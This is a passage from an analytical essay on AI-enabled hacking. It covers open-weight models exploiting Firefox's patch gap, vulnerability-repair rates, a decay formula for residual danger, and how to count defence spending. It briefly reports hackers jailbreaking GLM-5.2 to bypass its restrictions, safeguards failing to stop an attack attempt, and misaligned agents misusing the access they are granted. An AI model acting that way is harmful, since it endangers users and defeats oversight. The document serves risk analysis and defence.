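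Repairs increased elsewhere too. According to Security Magazine, Google fixed more than 800 security issues in Chrome between 12 May and 16 June, including 429 in one update. Epoch AI (2026), which tracks the public catalogue of software flaws known as CVEs, reports that notable organisations published about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

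Whether all this makes followers' models less dangerous depends on how many flaws remain. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is optimistic that AI will help defenders find zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's developer has had time to fix them. An attacker could traditionally spend months of expert work finding one, while defenders didn't have the resources to search for them all. If AI greatly reduces the work each search takes, attackers lose much of this advantage.

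Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. It also hasn't seen the model find any flaw that an elite human researcher would have missed. Mozilla finds this second result encouraging because it suggests that AI is not uncovering an endless supply of flaws beyond human understanding.

Defenders may have to repair nearly all of a program's flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that a model like Mythos Preview can find, and defenders repair 950. An attacker with an equally good model has a much harder search, but 50 flaws remain, and one or two may be enough for an attack. New code will also add flaws.

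Restricting the best models to selected defenders leaves other defenders without them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes an unnamed security researcher who uses frontier models to see which skills attackers will soon have. He worries that restrictions on American models will leave defenders less able to anticipate what comes next as Chinese models improve. But Axios notes that researchers can find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and the security company Aisle claims that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests.

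### The patch gap

Repairing a flaw can also help attackers, because the repair may show them where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so outsiders can see some fixes before users receive the update. The time between when a fix is published and when users receive it is called the patch gap.

Epoch AI measured how far an open-weight model could exploit this gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Opening a malicious web page would have been enough to let an attacker read any file on the user's computer and steal passwords saved in the browser. Firefox has about 200 million users.

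The six releases appeared between 17 September and 26 October, and each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The attacks relied on a previously unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version of Firefox released on 27 October, two days before the study came out. Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome, without success.

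The Firefox result is strong evidence that a capability can still be dangerous after defenders have had a few months to prepare. Mozilla was among the first to use Mythos Preview and made hundreds of repairs, yet about half a year later a model that anyone can download still attacked Firefox successfully. The Chrome result is more encouraging. Epoch AI's attack failed despite spending about a hundred times the cost of a successful Firefox attack, although Epoch warns that better models might succeed.

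Epoch AI ran the attacks in a laboratory, so the study shows what experts can do with GLM-5.3 but is not evidence that criminals have done the same. Still, the cost would deter few serious criminals, who could afford to try again after each new release.

Mozilla announced changes on the day the study appeared. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that an attacker may need to defeat more than one layer of the browser's defences. Mozilla plans to schedule some fixes so that attackers less often have clues about several layers at once. It already keeps some tests private until users have the fix, because the tests can reveal what triggers a flaw.

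Mozilla can do this fairly easily because it controls Firefox's updates. Many other organisations have to approve and install each update themselves. Hido Cohen of the security company Dream told Axios (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026) that his team had watched an attacker build a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, then aim it at government customers. He said most organisations wouldn't even have met to approve the patch by then.

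In two similar cases reported by Digital Today, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, after less than ten hours. These cases show how little time defenders already had, though not that open-weight models were responsible.

The experts Axios consulted expect AI to help defenders in the long run, through tools that find and repair flaws and write safer code from the start. For the next two to three years, however, they expect attackers to automate their work before defenders see these gains. That period is four to six times as long as a half-year lag. A longer lag would let defenders find more flaws in advance, but users would still need faster updates to protect them in the hours after a fix becomes public.

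### How much misuse has there been?

In July 2026, Kimi K3 failed to use any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run code of its choice, which suggested that open-weight models were still much less dangerous than the best closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may be greater than the threat.

Kimi K3 completed one attack on a simulated company network in tests by the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI. They infer from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation's designers had deliberately left a route through the network, which real networks may not have. But the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

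The reassuring part of the result was soon out of date. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about five weeks after the institutes reported on Kimi K3. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack about 12% of the time. If Kimi K3 had succeeded at that rate and each attempt were independent, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of failing all 41 times. The institutes and Anthropic may have set up their tests differently, but GLM-5.3 was probably a real advance over Kimi K3.

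There is less evidence about actual attacks. In August 2026 researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. The attack may not have used an open-weight model, because "open-source agent" can refer to the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, which can often work with a closed model too.

Criminals are at least interested in open-weight models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, and that some had used the model to find out how to bypass its own restrictions. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin said that attackers could use GLM-5.2 to adapt an attack to each system they break into, as a highly skilled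 human would.

These reports don't describe anything close to a catastrophe, which is some evidence against the more alarming predictions. But victims rarely know whether an attacker used a model, or which one, and GLM-5.3 has been available only since August.

### Who gains more from open models?

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in shows how an open-weight model can help defenders. The company needed to analyse its logs of what the intruder had done, but safeguards meant to stop attackers had hindered that work.

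The case fits the view of Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, that one successful defence can be reused against millions of attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. Quoted in The Next Web, he argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs.

Their disagreement is partly about how defences reach the people who need them. Copying a defensive program costs almost nothing, which supports Delangue's argument. But someone has to install it, check that it doesn't break anything and respond to its warnings. Hugging Face employs people who can set up a large AI model during an emergency. A hospital may have a small IT staff and equipment that it can't switch off for an update. So Delangue's argument works best for software that updates itself and for companies with good engineers, while Papadatos's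 works best for almost everyone else.

The Hugging Face case also doesn't prove that defenders need open weights. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse its requests, and a leading company could offer one to defenders it had vetted in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already have such arrangements for their strongest hacking models. But an open-weight model avoids the delay of vetting. It also spares a company from sending its logs to an outside provider, which it may be reluctant to do when an intruder has just stolen its passwords.

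Defenders can also use open-weight models to find flaws. Z.ai claims, according to Axios, that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. That count is well below the 10,000 that Glasswing's members found, and nobody else seems to have checked it. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that defenders can benefit from it.

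The evidence from 2026 favours Papadatos for now. Attackers can exploit some flaws within a day, and many organisations can't install a fix that fast. Delangue may be right in the long run, if more software repairs itself and AI leaves fewer flaws in new code.

### Which dangers does a delay of months reduce?

A delay helps only if defenders can do something useful with it. To see how much this matters, suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining weaknesses every H months. The share of the danger that remains when a capability spreads after L months is

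D = 2^(−L/H).

The table shows D for a lag of six months and for the same lag with a further delay of three months.

| Time to repair half the weaknesses (H) | Danger left after 6 months | Danger left after 9 months | Reduction from the extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4 points |
| 6 months | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 3 years | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| Never | 100% | 100% | None |

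Extra delay helps most when repairs take about as long as the lag. Defenders have nearly finished anyway if repairs are much faster, and three more months make little difference if repairs are much slower. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would have reduced the danger in the second row from 50% to about 47%.

The formula leaves out new weaknesses and assumes that defenders work steadily from the first day, so the real figures for D are probably higher, as the Firefox study suggests.

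**Software.** Browsers and other programs that update themselves are closest to the first row. Large organisations with old systems may be closer to the second, because each repair needs testing and approval. A delay of months probably helps them most.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to favour defenders of new software, but warns that the world is full of old programs. Many internet-connected devices have no security team to update them, and some can't accept updates at all. A camera or factory controller that can't be patched will be as vulnerable in a year as it is today, unless its owner replaces it or disconnects it from the internet.

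Most defences against **biological weapons** are slower. If Amodei is right that they would take years even in the best case, biology is near the third row, where half a year of preparation removes only about a tenth of the danger.

Some biological defences could be ready sooner. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing a universal flu vaccine and drugs that work against many viruses. A government could buy masks much faster than scientists could develop the vaccine. But masks limit the damage from a pandemic rather than prevent one, and DNA screening helps only if enough suppliers take part.

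Early warning is therefore especially valuable in biology. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of this kind. Defenders who started work then would have had more time than those who waited for proof that a model could give such help. Nobody has measured the lag in biology well enough to say how much time remains.

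Toner explicitly excludes loss of control from her argument. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people.

Repairing software flaws would still help somewhat. OpenAI's agents had to break into Hugging Face, and a repaired flaw stops an AI agent as well as it stops a person. But a misaligned agent may not need to break into anything. If a company lets an agent manage its accounts or servers, it can do harm with the access it already has. The agent's operator can limit that access and monitor the agent, but outside defenders can do little.

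A delay could also reduce the danger of loss of control by giving researchers at the leading companies time to find better alignment methods before followers build equally capable systems. This would work only if the followers then used the methods, so the value of a delay here depends mostly on whether the methods spread to other developers. By contrast, repaired software protects people even from developers who ignore safety.

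### Does defence spending belong in the total?

So far, safety investment has meant spending that makes AI systems less likely to cause severe harm. Mozilla's repairs reduce the harm that AI systems can cause without changing the systems themselves. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such work societal adaptation and define it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent.

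They recommend adaptation as a complement to the usual approach of controlling which AI systems developers build and how those systems spread. Their reasons are that this control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that restricting AI systems prevents beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

Any comparison of total effort with total risk has to include defence. In the invented Case A, where followers carry most of the risk, total risk is 10.1% a year. If better defences halved the risk from every developer's model, the total would fall to 5.2%. If they halved only the risk from hacking, and hacking made up half of each developer's risk, the total would fall to 7.7%. That is still a bigger improvement than a tenfold cut in the leaders' own risk, which without spillover would lower the total only to 9.6%.

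A sensible total would include only the extra spending prompted by AI. Hospitals would buy antivirus software and governments would prepare for pandemics even if nobody had invented language models, so counting everything that protects people would make the total meaningless. The total would include most of Mozilla's unusual burst of repairs in April, but not the 30 it ordinarily makes each month.

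The largest promise, $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, covers health as well as AI resilience, and resilience includes wider protection for society as well as safety research and testing. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year, but the announcement doesn't show how much it has spent since. Adding either figure to an estimate of current defence spending would therefore be a mistake.

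The cost of Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, is also hard to classify. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn credits both with doing a lot of good, but notes that the companies began to sell them as products after the initial funding. A company bears the cost when it gives defenders free use of a model, but if it sells them the same service, they pay and the company may make a profit. The same defensive work would therefore appear in different budgets.

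Much of the cost of defence falls outside AI companies, because somebody has to repair the flaws their models find. Suppose each repair takes an engineer two days, and an engineer costs $250,000 for a year of 220 working days. Mozilla's 423 repairs in April would then have cost about $1 million, and repairing 10,000 flaws would cost about $23 million. The true figures could be several times higher or lower, since some repairs take an hour and others take weeks. This spending would appear in an AI company's safety budget only if the company paid for the repairs.

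Counting defence therefore makes total safety investment larger and less concentrated in a few companies, because browser developers, hospitals and public health agencies all contribute. But the money may still not reach those who need it most. Mozilla had early access to one of the best models and engineers who knew how to use it, while the maker of a cheap internet-connected camera may have nobody to write a fix.
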